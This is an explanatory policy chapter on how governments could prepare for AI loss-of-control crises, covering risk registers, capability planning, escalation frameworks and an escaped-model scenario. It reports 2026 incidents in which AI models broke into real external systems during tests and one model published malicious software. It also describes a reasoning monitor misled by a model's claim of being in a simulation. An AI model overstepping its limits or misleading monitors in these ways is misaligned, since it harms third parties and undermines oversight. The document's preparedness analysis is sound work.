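A warning about a dangerous AI model does little good if the officials who receive it have no plan, trained staff or legal power to act. Preparedness means arranging these things beforehand. No government can prepare for every disaster, so many assess national risks first and then plan for the ones that look most serious. The United States and the United Kingdom both work this way, and both have had trouble fitting AI into this process.

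### The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the government to assess the worst risks and plan for the aftermath. The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, so a permanent tyranny would not count. It defines a global catastrophe as anything that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide, with no minimum number of deaths. Its examples include threats from "emerging technologies" but not AI by name.

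An early version of the U.S. bill would have required the president to set up an interagency committee within 90 days. Senators removed this requirement, and the final Act gives the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, who must work with officials from across the government, including NASA and the Treasury. They had to report to Congress within a year and must report again every ten years. A draft in the Congressional Record (2022) lists the later steps as an annex to federal emergency plans, an exercise to test the annex, and recommendations. The annex is supposed to contain a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe.

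*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned from RAND, compares AI with asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes over the next 30 years. It estimates that the largest volcanic eruptions happen about once in 15,000 years, but gives no figure for AI. It describes the likelihood of an AI catastrophe as "deeply uncertain" and reports little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. According to the assessment, AI might make the other risks worse, destabilise society and critical infrastructure, or disempower humanity.

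They also listed ways to reduce each risk. For AI, these include a pause until safety protocols exist, human oversight of high-risk decisions, and the ability to roll systems back. But they marked AI "not applicable" under response and recovery because its pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

This is a poor reason, because the same table recommends stockpiling food and medicine and arranging for government to continue in a nuclear war, even though estimates of the chance of one this century range from negligible to more than 80%. Those stockpiles would also help if an AI system disabled the power grid for whatever reason, even if, as RAND could reply, the direct effects of nuclear weapons are well understood and nobody knows what an AI catastrophe would look like. Benjamin Boudreaux and Nidhi Kalra, who both worked on the assessment, helped write an outline of a response plan for loss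 of control a year later, so RAND researchers evidently no longer think the question is inapplicable.

The recommendations have a similar problem. Willis and colleagues advise governments to develop plans when "adequate evidence" supports the risk assessments, but also to adapt their planning to uncertainties that nobody can resolve. A government that followed only the first recommendation would plan for AI last, because the evidence for its risk assessment is the weakest.

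The rest of the Act has produced little that the public can see. Homeland Security does not seem to have published the strategy or the results of an exercise to test it, although PolicyRisk, a website on US policy, lists the Act as current law in 2026. The next report to Congress is not due until December 2033. That interval might be adequate for supervolcano risk but is far too long for AI risk.

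### The UK risk register

The UK government updates its assessment much more often. It publishes the National Risk Register, a public version of its classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, a lead department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The department then scores the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

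Critics have long objected to what these rules leave out. Hilton told a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the assessment excluded emerging risks more than two years away and any risk less likely than once in 100,000 years. The UK Government has since extended the two-year limit to five years for accidents and natural hazards, but not for malicious risks, because malicious threats change faster. The five-year period would cover an AI model that escaped by accident, while the two-year period would cover a terrorist who used AI to design a virus.

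The likelihood floor would not necessarily exclude AI. A 1% chance of AI causing human extinction over the next 75 years would mean an average annual risk of about 1 in 7,500, which is 13 times the floor. An estimate a hundred times lower would fall below the floor. Hilton objects that a floor requires a reasonably accurate estimate, and that nobody has one for such risks.

The government has left AI out for a different reason. It separates acute risks, which are sudden events that call for an emergency response, from chronic risks, which wear down the economy or security over many years. It treats AI as a chronic risk and covers it in a separate analysis, although departments must explain how AI could worsen the acute risks. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control. The minister Dan Jarvis replied, in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence*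 (2026), that the science department's AI risk register already contains such scenarios.

Officials have considered loss of control, but the chronic label fits it poorly. That label suits gradual changes, such as the spread of AI through the job market, whereas a model that copies itself out of a laboratory overnight is a sudden event that needs an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk.

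### Influenza plans and COVID-19

The UK's experience with COVID-19 shows that a government can rank a risk correctly and still prepare badly for it. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a committee report from 2021, notes that the UK had listed a pandemic among its most significant risks for over a decade. Officials had heard other countries call their system a gold standard. But they had planned for influenza, and estimated in the risk register that other emerging diseases might cause up to 100 deaths. Members heard in a later debate, recorded in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), that COVID-19 had killed some 211,000 people.

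The mistake affected what the government could do. According to Hilton, the health department's strategy contained little on slowing transmission beyond isolating the sick and possibly closing schools, and nothing on lockdowns. The department also failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease. Civil servants Hilton interviewed thought the estimates had been justifiable at the time, but papers available in 2017 had warned that pandemics other than influenza could kill millions.

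Hilton traces the error partly to reliance on recent events. Officials added volcanic ash to the assessment only after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s showed that it was likely. An unprecedented risk has no past events to count. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of an AI catastrophe with 10 million deaths at 1 in 1,000, and another at 1 in a million. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year on the first estimate and 10 on the second. If floods have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, AI ranks far above or far below them, depending on which expert the government asks.

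The impact scale also has a ceiling. In the version Hilton describes, each step covers about five times as many deaths as the one before, but everything above 1,000 deaths scores 5. COVID-19 and the death of everyone in Britain therefore both score 5, although they would score 8 and 11 if the steps continued.

COVID-19 is an imperfect example of an unprecedented risk, because SARS had given governments a warning. It is better evidence that one detailed scenario can mislead planners even about a familiar danger, and this problem is likely to be worse for AI. The UK government's pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published in July. Officials are also reviewing the national risk assessment so that it considers several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from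 2027.

### Testing what a government can do

A government can also check whether it has the abilities that many emergencies would require, such as evacuating a town or restoring telephone service. The UK does this through its National Capabilities Assessment. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team looked for weaknesses in the assessment. The Cabinet Office says it is addressing "systemic findings" but does not say what they are.

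This is a better basis for AI planning than a ranking, but it still has some of the register's limits, because the assessment tests preparations against planning assumptions that officials derive from the register's worst-case scenarios. If none of those scenarios involves an escaped model, the government could do well on all 23 capabilities without checking whether it could shut down rented servers.

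*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to supply the missing scenarios, based on a planning method that armed forces and emergency agencies already use. It starts from the premise that officials can say what they would need to do in an AI crisis, even though nobody can say how likely one is. The paper extends to governments the idea behind companies' if-then commitments, which is to decide on an action before knowing when it will be necessary.

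Scenario lists can be biased too. The US government once built a list of required capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues therefore choose three yes-or-no axes for each class of threat and look for a scenario to fit every combination:

| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI recursively improved itself? |
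| Power concentration | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Is access concentrated? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Is access concentrated? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three axes give eight combinations, and when several scenarios fit one combination, the team keeps only the most severe. Four classes should therefore give 32 scenarios, although the paper refers to 28 in one place and 29 in another. The method makes the choice of scenarios easy to inspect, but another team could choose different axes and get a different list.

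Each response capability pairs a function with a target. "Contain" and "compute", for example, together mean the ability to cut an AI system off from the processors it runs on. The full list has 65 such pairs. Raters consider each one against each scenario and first answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
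- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically replace it?

They then give two scores from 1 to 3. The effectiveness score runs from no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. The externalities score measures the harm done by the action itself, from money and effort alone to damage that lasts for years or falls on people whom the crisis hardly threatened. Keeping the scores separate prevents a drastic measure from looking mediocre when it is both very effective and very harmful.

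The ratings do not settle what to buy, because governments want different things. Mengesha and colleagues offer five decision rules and count the share of scenarios in which a capability satisfies each:

| Rule | What a capability must do |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Be applicable and at least partly effective, without severe externalities |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe externalities |
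| Do-no-harm | Be at least partly effective and cost only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Be at least partly effective and have no substitute |
| Worst-case | Meet the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

The name "no-regret" is too strong, since the rule allows the middle level of externalities, which the paper calls "significant". None of the rules gives more weight to more likely scenarios. This avoids having to estimate likelihood, but adding three more cyberattack scenarios would raise the priority of every capability useful against cyberattacks.

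### What the pilot found

The team tested the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities and rated each case at most twice. Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and taking joint international action, ranked at or near the top under most rules. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were necessary. Raters also thought governments would have to prepare nearly all of the capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control but only 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies can do part of the work.

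If the finding about loss of control is right, partial preparation is worth much less than it seems. If a response needs all 12 capabilities and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the whole response has only a 28% chance of working. To raise that to 90%, each capability would need a more than 99% chance of working. However, a measure also counts as "necessary" if another necessary measure depends on it, so a long chain of connected steps will almost automatically produce a high count of necessary measures.

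Mengesha and colleagues' other main finding is that the ranking hardly changes with the rule. They suggest that a government could therefore act before it has settled how much risk to accept. But the similarity partly reflects how the rules are defined. Four of the five set the same minimum effectiveness, and any response that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm test also passes the no-regret test. The decisive-only rule sets a higher minimum, and the ranking changes sharply under it. Mobilising institutions meets that rule in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use meets it in 32%, the highest share of any response.

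These results are very weak evidence about what any government should buy, as the team largely accepts. The 52 unrated capabilities might include several that would rank above the current top ones. Some cases had only one rater, so nobody can tell whether a second would have agreed, and the raters belonged to the team that wrote the scenarios. Only seven scenarios counted as existential. The pilot does show that a small team can carry out the procedure.

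A full exercise would require 9,100 judgements from each person who rates everything, because it covers 65 capabilities, 28 scenarios and five criteria. The team has tried using language models as raters, but says that someone must first check the models' ratings against those of experts.

The advice on coordination is sensible even without the pilot. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and to check their contacts with developers, suppliers and allied regulators. Both steps require few resources. They cite Chatham House work that found governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, although the networks would have been more useful if they had been in place beforehand.

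### An escaped model as a worked example

Mengesha and colleagues mention a loss-of-control scenario in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself from its developer's computers to rented cloud servers. If one company controls the model, the model has not improved itself, and it goes on to damage physical infrastructure, a rater in Britain could consider the ability to cut off the rented servers.

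The method first asks when the government would use this ability. The rater divides the crisis into points in time and looks for the first at which the answer to three questions is yes:

| Point in time | Is there a need? | Would the government know, and agree to act? | Could it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies itself to one provider's servers | Yes | No, because nobody has told it | Yes |
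| Two hours later, the developer reports the escape | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the servers are in Britain |
| A day later, copies are running in five countries | Yes | Yes | Only in part |

The rater would judge the cut-off at the second point. It might score 3 for effectiveness, because it could end the crisis, and 2 for externalities, because other customers use the same servers. It is probably necessary. It is deployable only if officials could arrange it within a day, before the copies spread.

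The first difficulty is detection, because the developer or the cloud provider would probably notice the escape before any official did. SB 53 might not oblige a Californian developer to report it, so British officials could easily miss their best chance to act.

It is less clear than it should be which department would lead the response to an AI loss-of-control crisis. The science department would be the natural lead because it keeps the register that contains these scenarios. But if the model attacked the power grid, the energy department and the NCSC would also have strong claims to lead. According to the UK Government (2025), internal plans for each catastrophic risk divide the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department. A risk that the government classes as chronic may have no such plan. Mengesha and colleagues also found that no body is responsible for working out which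 AI response capabilities departments collectively need.

The most obvious legal power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations if an emergency has occurred or is about to occur and existing law is not enough. Lawyers could dispute whether this test was met if the escaped model had not yet harmed anyone. The regulations also would not apply to servers abroad. The government did not use the Act for COVID-19. It relied on a public health law from 1984 and on the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in six days. That is very fast for a statute, but in six days a model that doubled its copies every day would go from one copy to 64.

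On these assumptions the cut-off fails the deployable gate, so the government would have to prepare it in advance. It could draft the regulations now, choose the lead department and agree on out-of-hours contacts with cloud providers, all without estimating how likely the escape is.

### A single body for extreme risks

Some scholars would give one organisation responsibility for all such risks. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, propose a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks in New Zealand, working with a select committee. They argue that ordinary departments are too busy with daily business to look far ahead, and that someone has to compare risks across departments because each thinks its own are important. New Zealand's risk register was secret, and its pandemic plans, like Britain's, had focused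 on influenza.

The commissioner would be independent of ministers and the election cycle, and would report publicly. Boyd and Wilson also considered a team in the prime minister's department, which would be closer to power but easier to politicise. They accept that governments could ignore the commissioner's advice, as governments sometimes seem to do with the country's environment commissioner.

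Under the UK's lead-department system, departments have specialist staff, contacts and legal powers that a commissioner would mostly lack, so a commissioner would be better suited to preparing for a crisis than to managing one. The commissioner could usefully ask every year which department would lead if an AI model escaped, and publish the answer.

Risks would still be hard to compare under a single body. Boyd and Wilson want their proposed body to rank catastrophes by the expected harm that action could avert each year, which requires the same likelihood estimates that fail for AI. They also call for decision methods suited to deep uncertainty, and the body would have to rely mainly on these for AI.

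On 4 October 2026, US President Trump announced a task force for AI alone, called the "Super Intelligence Force" and led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Little else is publicly known about its remit. An intelligence chief is well placed to find out what foreign developers are doing, but has no general authority to shut down a company's servers or organise relief after a disaster. The task force would have to rely on other agencies for both unless the president gives it those powers.

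## Response plans for AI outside human control

Plans for dealing with an AI model that has escaped are still mostly outlines. Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework, cited earlier on hardening infrastructure, offers the first classification that matches types of lost control to particular responses. It sorts cases by whether people could regain control, what caused the loss, and how drastic the response would have to be.

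### Sorting cases of lost control

The framework uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, a response plan cannot help, so only work done beforehand is useful. Gruetzemacher expects some of these cases to leave people alive but permanently marginalised.

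During a crisis, officials could not tell recoverable cases from hopeless ones, because nobody would know whether control could be regained until they had tried. Giving up on a recoverable case would lose the only chance to regain control, which is worse than responding to a hopeless one and adding to a disaster that is already permanent. A government should therefore respond unless it is almost certain that nothing will work.

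Recoverable cases are either adversarial or accidental. Adversarial cases, in which an AI system intentionally works against human control, are much like the agency risks in the three-layer scheme. In accidental cases, no system intends the outcome. For example, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money too quickly for people to intervene, or institutions might depend on AI for so long that their staff forget how to work without it.

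The last division is by severity:

| Class | Limits on critical infrastructure | Measures in adversarial cases | Measures in accidental cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None that matter beyond a single site | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, compulsory human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, joint international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks |
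| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic harm | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Class 0 fits badly with the definition of loss of control, which covers only incidents where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The class includes incidents that a developer could easily stop without help. It is still useful, because someone has to deal with small incidents before they become large ones.

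### Circuit-breakers and escalation

A circuit-breaker is an automatic cut-off that people install in advance and can reset quickly. US stock exchanges, for example, suspend trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and nuclear reactors and power grids have similar safeguards. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents because accidents may unfold faster than people can make decisions and usually stop once the systems involved are disconnected. If the breaker fails, it should leave those systems disconnected.

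Automatic action makes sense only where false alarms do little harm. If 1,000 data centres each have a breaker that trips wrongly once every ten years, there will be 100 false alarms a year, which is tolerable if each one stops a single data centre for an hour. The same error rate would be far too high for a breaker that shut down a country's power supply. Gruetzemacher therefore considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, except perhaps with extreme thresholds in case people have lost the ability to act themselves.

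An adversarial AI can adapt to whatever people do, and it would still be dangerous after a reset. The framework therefore calls for escalation through increasingly severe steps, in which people authorise each step and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. This escalation ladder comes from nuclear strategy, where it is also used to signal resolve to the other side. Here its main purpose is to keep the response proportionate and to require more senior approval for more harmful measures.

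Gruetzemacher suggests officials move up a class when the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the new measures would cause. For Class 2, the framework also requires extremely confident verification and authorisation at the highest political level. These requirements protect people from a disastrous false alarm, but they sometimes mean acting too late. They seem too strict if only expected deaths matter, since a worldwide power shutdown that killed 80 million people would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point. But an estimate that precise, made during an emergency, would be little better than a guess.

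Gradual dependence on AI fits poorly in the accidental category. No sudden event would trip a circuit-breaker, and cutting off systems that hospitals and banks had relied on for years could itself cause a disaster. Because circuit-breakers suit only fast accidents, slow ones need early measures like those Sienicki and Sienicki suggest, such as retaining human expertise.

### From detection to recovery

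The framework assumes that people would deal with an incident in five steps:

1. Detection: someone notices that an AI system may be outside human control.
2. Verification: experts check that the alarm is genuine.
3. Containment: the authorities stop the system from operating freely, usually by restricting the computers, networks or power it needs.
4. Neutralisation: specialists remove the threat while the restrictions are still in place.
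5. Recovery: governments and companies restore services and learn from what happened.

These steps closely follow standard practice for computer security incidents. A 2012 guide from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a cycle of preparation, detection, analysis, containment, eradication, recovery and review. Gruetzemacher separates verification from detection and moves most of the preparation into resilience.

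The order matters most for containment and neutralisation, because if the authorities restored the networks before removing the threat, they would have to start again. A company with infected computers can usually disconnect them, wipe them and restore its backups while the rest of the economy carries on. After a Class 1 or 2 shutdown, every extra day of neutralisation could interrupt supplies of food and medicine, so leaders would face great pressure to reconnect too early. The surest solution would be to replace the equipment or leave the restrictions in place indefinitely, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would accept this unless the damage was already close to existential.

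Under the framework, a recovery that quickly restored the power supply but left a few people with permanent emergency powers would be inadequate, because society would have lost much of its ability to change course.

The framework does not develop detection or verification. This is a serious gap because Class 2 measures depend on very confident verification, and officials must know whether a case is accidental or adversarial before they can choose between a reset and a long shutdown.

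### What other plans count as loss of control

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that writers on the subject rarely start by defining control. The definition affects when an emergency plan would apply and who would carry it out.

RAND published two relevant papers in 2025. The outline by Boudreaux and colleagues focuses on the institutions a government would need before it could respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, covers detection, escalation and containment. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, grades cases by severity and duration in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has published several papers, including a 2026 framework by Jess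 Whittlestone and Hamish Hobbs.

| Plan | What counts as loss of control | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results | Developers prepare containment; governments set criteria and consider compulsory reporting |
| Apollo Research | Deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control | Policymakers, together with those who decide where AI is used and what it may do |
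| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | An AI system is misaligned, resists correction and has enough power to matter | The UK government, with new powers |
| Gruetzemacher | Nobody controls the AI, and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all | Developers first, then increasingly senior officials |

The broader definitions are better for early warning. According to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AISI funds, counted over 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June. These included cases of AI systems lying or ignoring instructions. Few if any would meet Gruetzemacher's definition. A government could reasonably track all 300, but it would need a much narrower definition before giving anyone the power to shut down a network.

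In the Apollo playbook, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) also want governments to act before control is lost. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, the means to cause serious loss of control, and a malfunction or misaligned goal would be enough to trigger it. Their plan focuses on limiting where organisations deploy an AI system, what it can do there and what it has permission to do. These limits would often count as prevention in the three-layer scheme, although the playbook presents them as preparedness.

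In *Scheming in the wild*, another paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) search public sources for real cases of AI systems covertly pursuing misaligned goals. This usefully supplements laboratory tests, because models may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. But public reports mostly cover what users happen to notice, and are unlikely to reveal a model misbehaving inside its developer's own network.

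None of these plans makes one body fully responsible. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so a developer and a government could each wait for the other to declare an emergency. Gruetzemacher argues that, without major new regulation, only developers are likely to be able to stop an adversarial case before it goes beyond Class 0. This is plausible because developers control the computers that run new models, but they also have commercial reasons to hope an alarm is false.

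British officials may not be able to take over at that point. According to Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre's September 2025 report concluded that the government lacks the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. When an MP asked in February 2026 how ministers coordinated preparations across government for loss of control, the science minister Kanishka Narayan described research and funding. China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), but the listing does not show that China has a workable plan for an escaped model.

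### The 2026 testing incidents

Several incidents in 2026 provide a modest check on these plans. In each, an AI model entered real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The incidents were far less serious than the scenarios the plans address, because no model spread beyond human control and nobody had to shut down any infrastructure.

Four of the incidents involved Anthropic's Claude models. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how it found the first three:

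| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the three incidents took place |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own test runs, found possible cases and stopped all cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identified all three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the three affected organisations |
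| 30 July | Anthropic published its account |

The company acted quickly once it started looking, but a competitor's disclosure prompted the search. The two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. The July account does not mention telling any government agency, whatever the incident-reporting laws required. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, that its original search had missed.

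No attack seems to have ended because a human intervened. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed before the public repository's own security system removed it about an hour later. Much like a small circuit-breaker, the removal was automatic and fast, and it limited the damage without anyone needing to understand the model's intentions.

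An internal research model stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real. This may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This suggests that every test should include a simple way for the model to stop.

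The incidents also show how hard it would be to tell an accident from an adversary. In July Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, after much more analysis, it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. But it found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned exercises. The models were therefore not adversarial in Gruetzemacher's sense, but their behaviour was too harmful to blame only on the faulty set-up. Officials in a crisis could not wait weeks for this kind of diagnosis, so they would probably have to contain the system first and decide later whether a quick reset was safe.

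Better monitoring could help. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch and block this behaviour. Another monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled it. A circuit-breaker should therefore depend on what a system does, not only on its explanation. These are the company's own findings, and it has given METR access to staff and transcripts for an independent investigation.

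AISI had a similar incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during an AISI test that deliberately gave the model internet access. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, by the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), rates the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI together as level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (the means of control are compromised).

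### Whether a response is possible

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would defeat any attempt to stop it. If they are right about every dangerous system, all these plans are useless. Gruetzemacher replies that people do not have to outsmart such a system if they can constrain it with physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control, and power stations could keep a manual shutdown that nobody can override through a network.

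The reply is strongest for systems that need a lot of electricity and hardware, which people can physically control. It is weaker where people are the safeguard. Gruetzemacher accepts that an AI might persuade someone to help it, but argues that hardening would at least force it to rely on such uncertain methods, which might fail or reveal what it was doing. The added uncertainty might also deter it from trying, though a system that expected its developer to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

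Hardening also has to be nearly complete. If the ability to recover control depended on 50 safeguards, each with an independent 98% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be only 36%. Gruetzemacher calls for an exhaustive list of such safeguards but does not know which organisation could manage the work. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against AISI's hardened test network suggests that ordinary computer security is unlikely to be enough, though that test did not include the kind of physical controls the framework recommends.

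In a 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer examined three existing tools for countering a rogue AI that has spread around the world: specialised AI, a global internet shutdown, and the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. He concluded that these tools were unlikely to be reliable or effective, and that a country acting alone at short notice would probably achieve too little. The pulse is also an extreme example of response risk, because other governments could mistake the explosion for an attack.

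The two views therefore disagree most about what happens before an AI has spread. People can respond if there is a period when a system is dangerous enough to be noticed but still weak enough to stop. A system that planned ahead would have good reason to hide during that period. The Claude models did not hide their actions, yet months passed before anyone noticed. Much of that delay occurred because nobody checked the logs, a problem far easier to fix than deliberate concealment.

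Nobody yet knows how often there would be a period when a response could still succeed, but that uncertainty is a reason to prepare. Suppose a response could succeed in only one case in five, and good preparation raised its chance of success in those cases from 10% to 60%. Preparation would then avert 10% of all the disasters. That is worthwhile, but most of the danger would still have to be addressed by preventing AI from escaping human control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that simulated a robot insurgency. Participants acting as senior US security officials wanted a detailed response plan, rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and stronger infrastructure before the crisis began.

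A country could harden its own power stations, but it could not contain an AI system running in another country without getting that country's help or violating its sovereignty. Gruetzemacher calls this one of the framework's largest gaps. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a G20 agreement in 2027 to keep AI working for humanity's benefit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The most useful provisions for response would be modest. Each country would name a contact with the authority to disconnect a data centre, and countries would agree on what evidence would persuade that person to do it.

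## Resilience when dangerous AI is already widespread

Disconnecting a data centre doesn't stop people from using a model that thousands have already downloaded. Governments can then only influence what people do with the model and how much harm follows. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or how far they spread. Liu and colleagues had made a similar case for adapting to existential hazards in general.

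### Why dangerous capabilities spread

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls quickly. By one estimate, the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at this rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in six years, and a regulator used to watching a few companies would have to watch thousands of small groups. Bernardi and colleagues consider oversight on that scale impractical and undesirable.

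Safeguards do not spread as reliably as capabilities. Some developers release models without them, small teams can cheaply remove them from downloaded models, and thieves can steal private models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that openly downloadable models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this kind of interval an "adaptation buffer" because defenders can use it to prepare.

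Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement limits on models, and they recommend releasing new models in stages to give society more time to adapt. Adaptation and limits on models therefore partly depend on each other.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

The framework divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Limits on models act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three.

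One of the paper's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. State hackers have already cut off power in Ukrainian cities without using AI, and AI could give much smaller groups the same ability.

| Type of measure | What it reduces | Examples for an attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | Prosecute attackers across borders; detect intruders before they strike |
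| Defence | Initial harm, if someone attacks | Use AI to find and patch flaws; share warnings between operators |
| Remedy | Wider damage, if the power fails | Give hospitals backup power; rehearse restarting the grid |

Suppose such groups make 20 attempts a year, one in ten causes a blackout, and each blackout kills 500 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Halving the attempts, the success rate and the deaths per blackout would cut the toll to 125.

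This calculation assumes that blackouts happen separately. If AI agents attacked 50 grids at once, there might not be enough engineers and spare transformers to carry out every restart plan, and each blackout would kill more people. Simultaneous failures matter far more for extinction risk than the average attack.

Avoidance and defence are hard to tell apart. The paper lists detecting intrusions under avoidance, but puts information-sharing networks, which also help to detect attacks, under defence. This hardly matters for brainstorming, which is the framework's main purpose, but it would matter to an official using the categories to divide a budget.

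Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to adapt by continually identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work. In the three-layer scheme, resilience affects only e, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. A country that could protect its hospitals from a new kind of attack within months would be resilient by Bernardi and colleagues' definition, but that ability would hardly change e.

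The framework is less convincing for another of its examples, in which institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI. The suggested remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers. That works only while officials still have the power and knowledge to remove them. Society would therefore have to rely mostly on avoidance, such as limits on automation in government.

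### The case for putting resilience first

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call for resilience to be the centre of AI policy. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did.

Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that a model often cannot distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. A criminal preparing a fraudulent email might ask it to summarise someone's public profile and then write a persuasive message. Each request looks innocent, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the attack without assessing anyone's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly screen purchases of materials for biological weapons.

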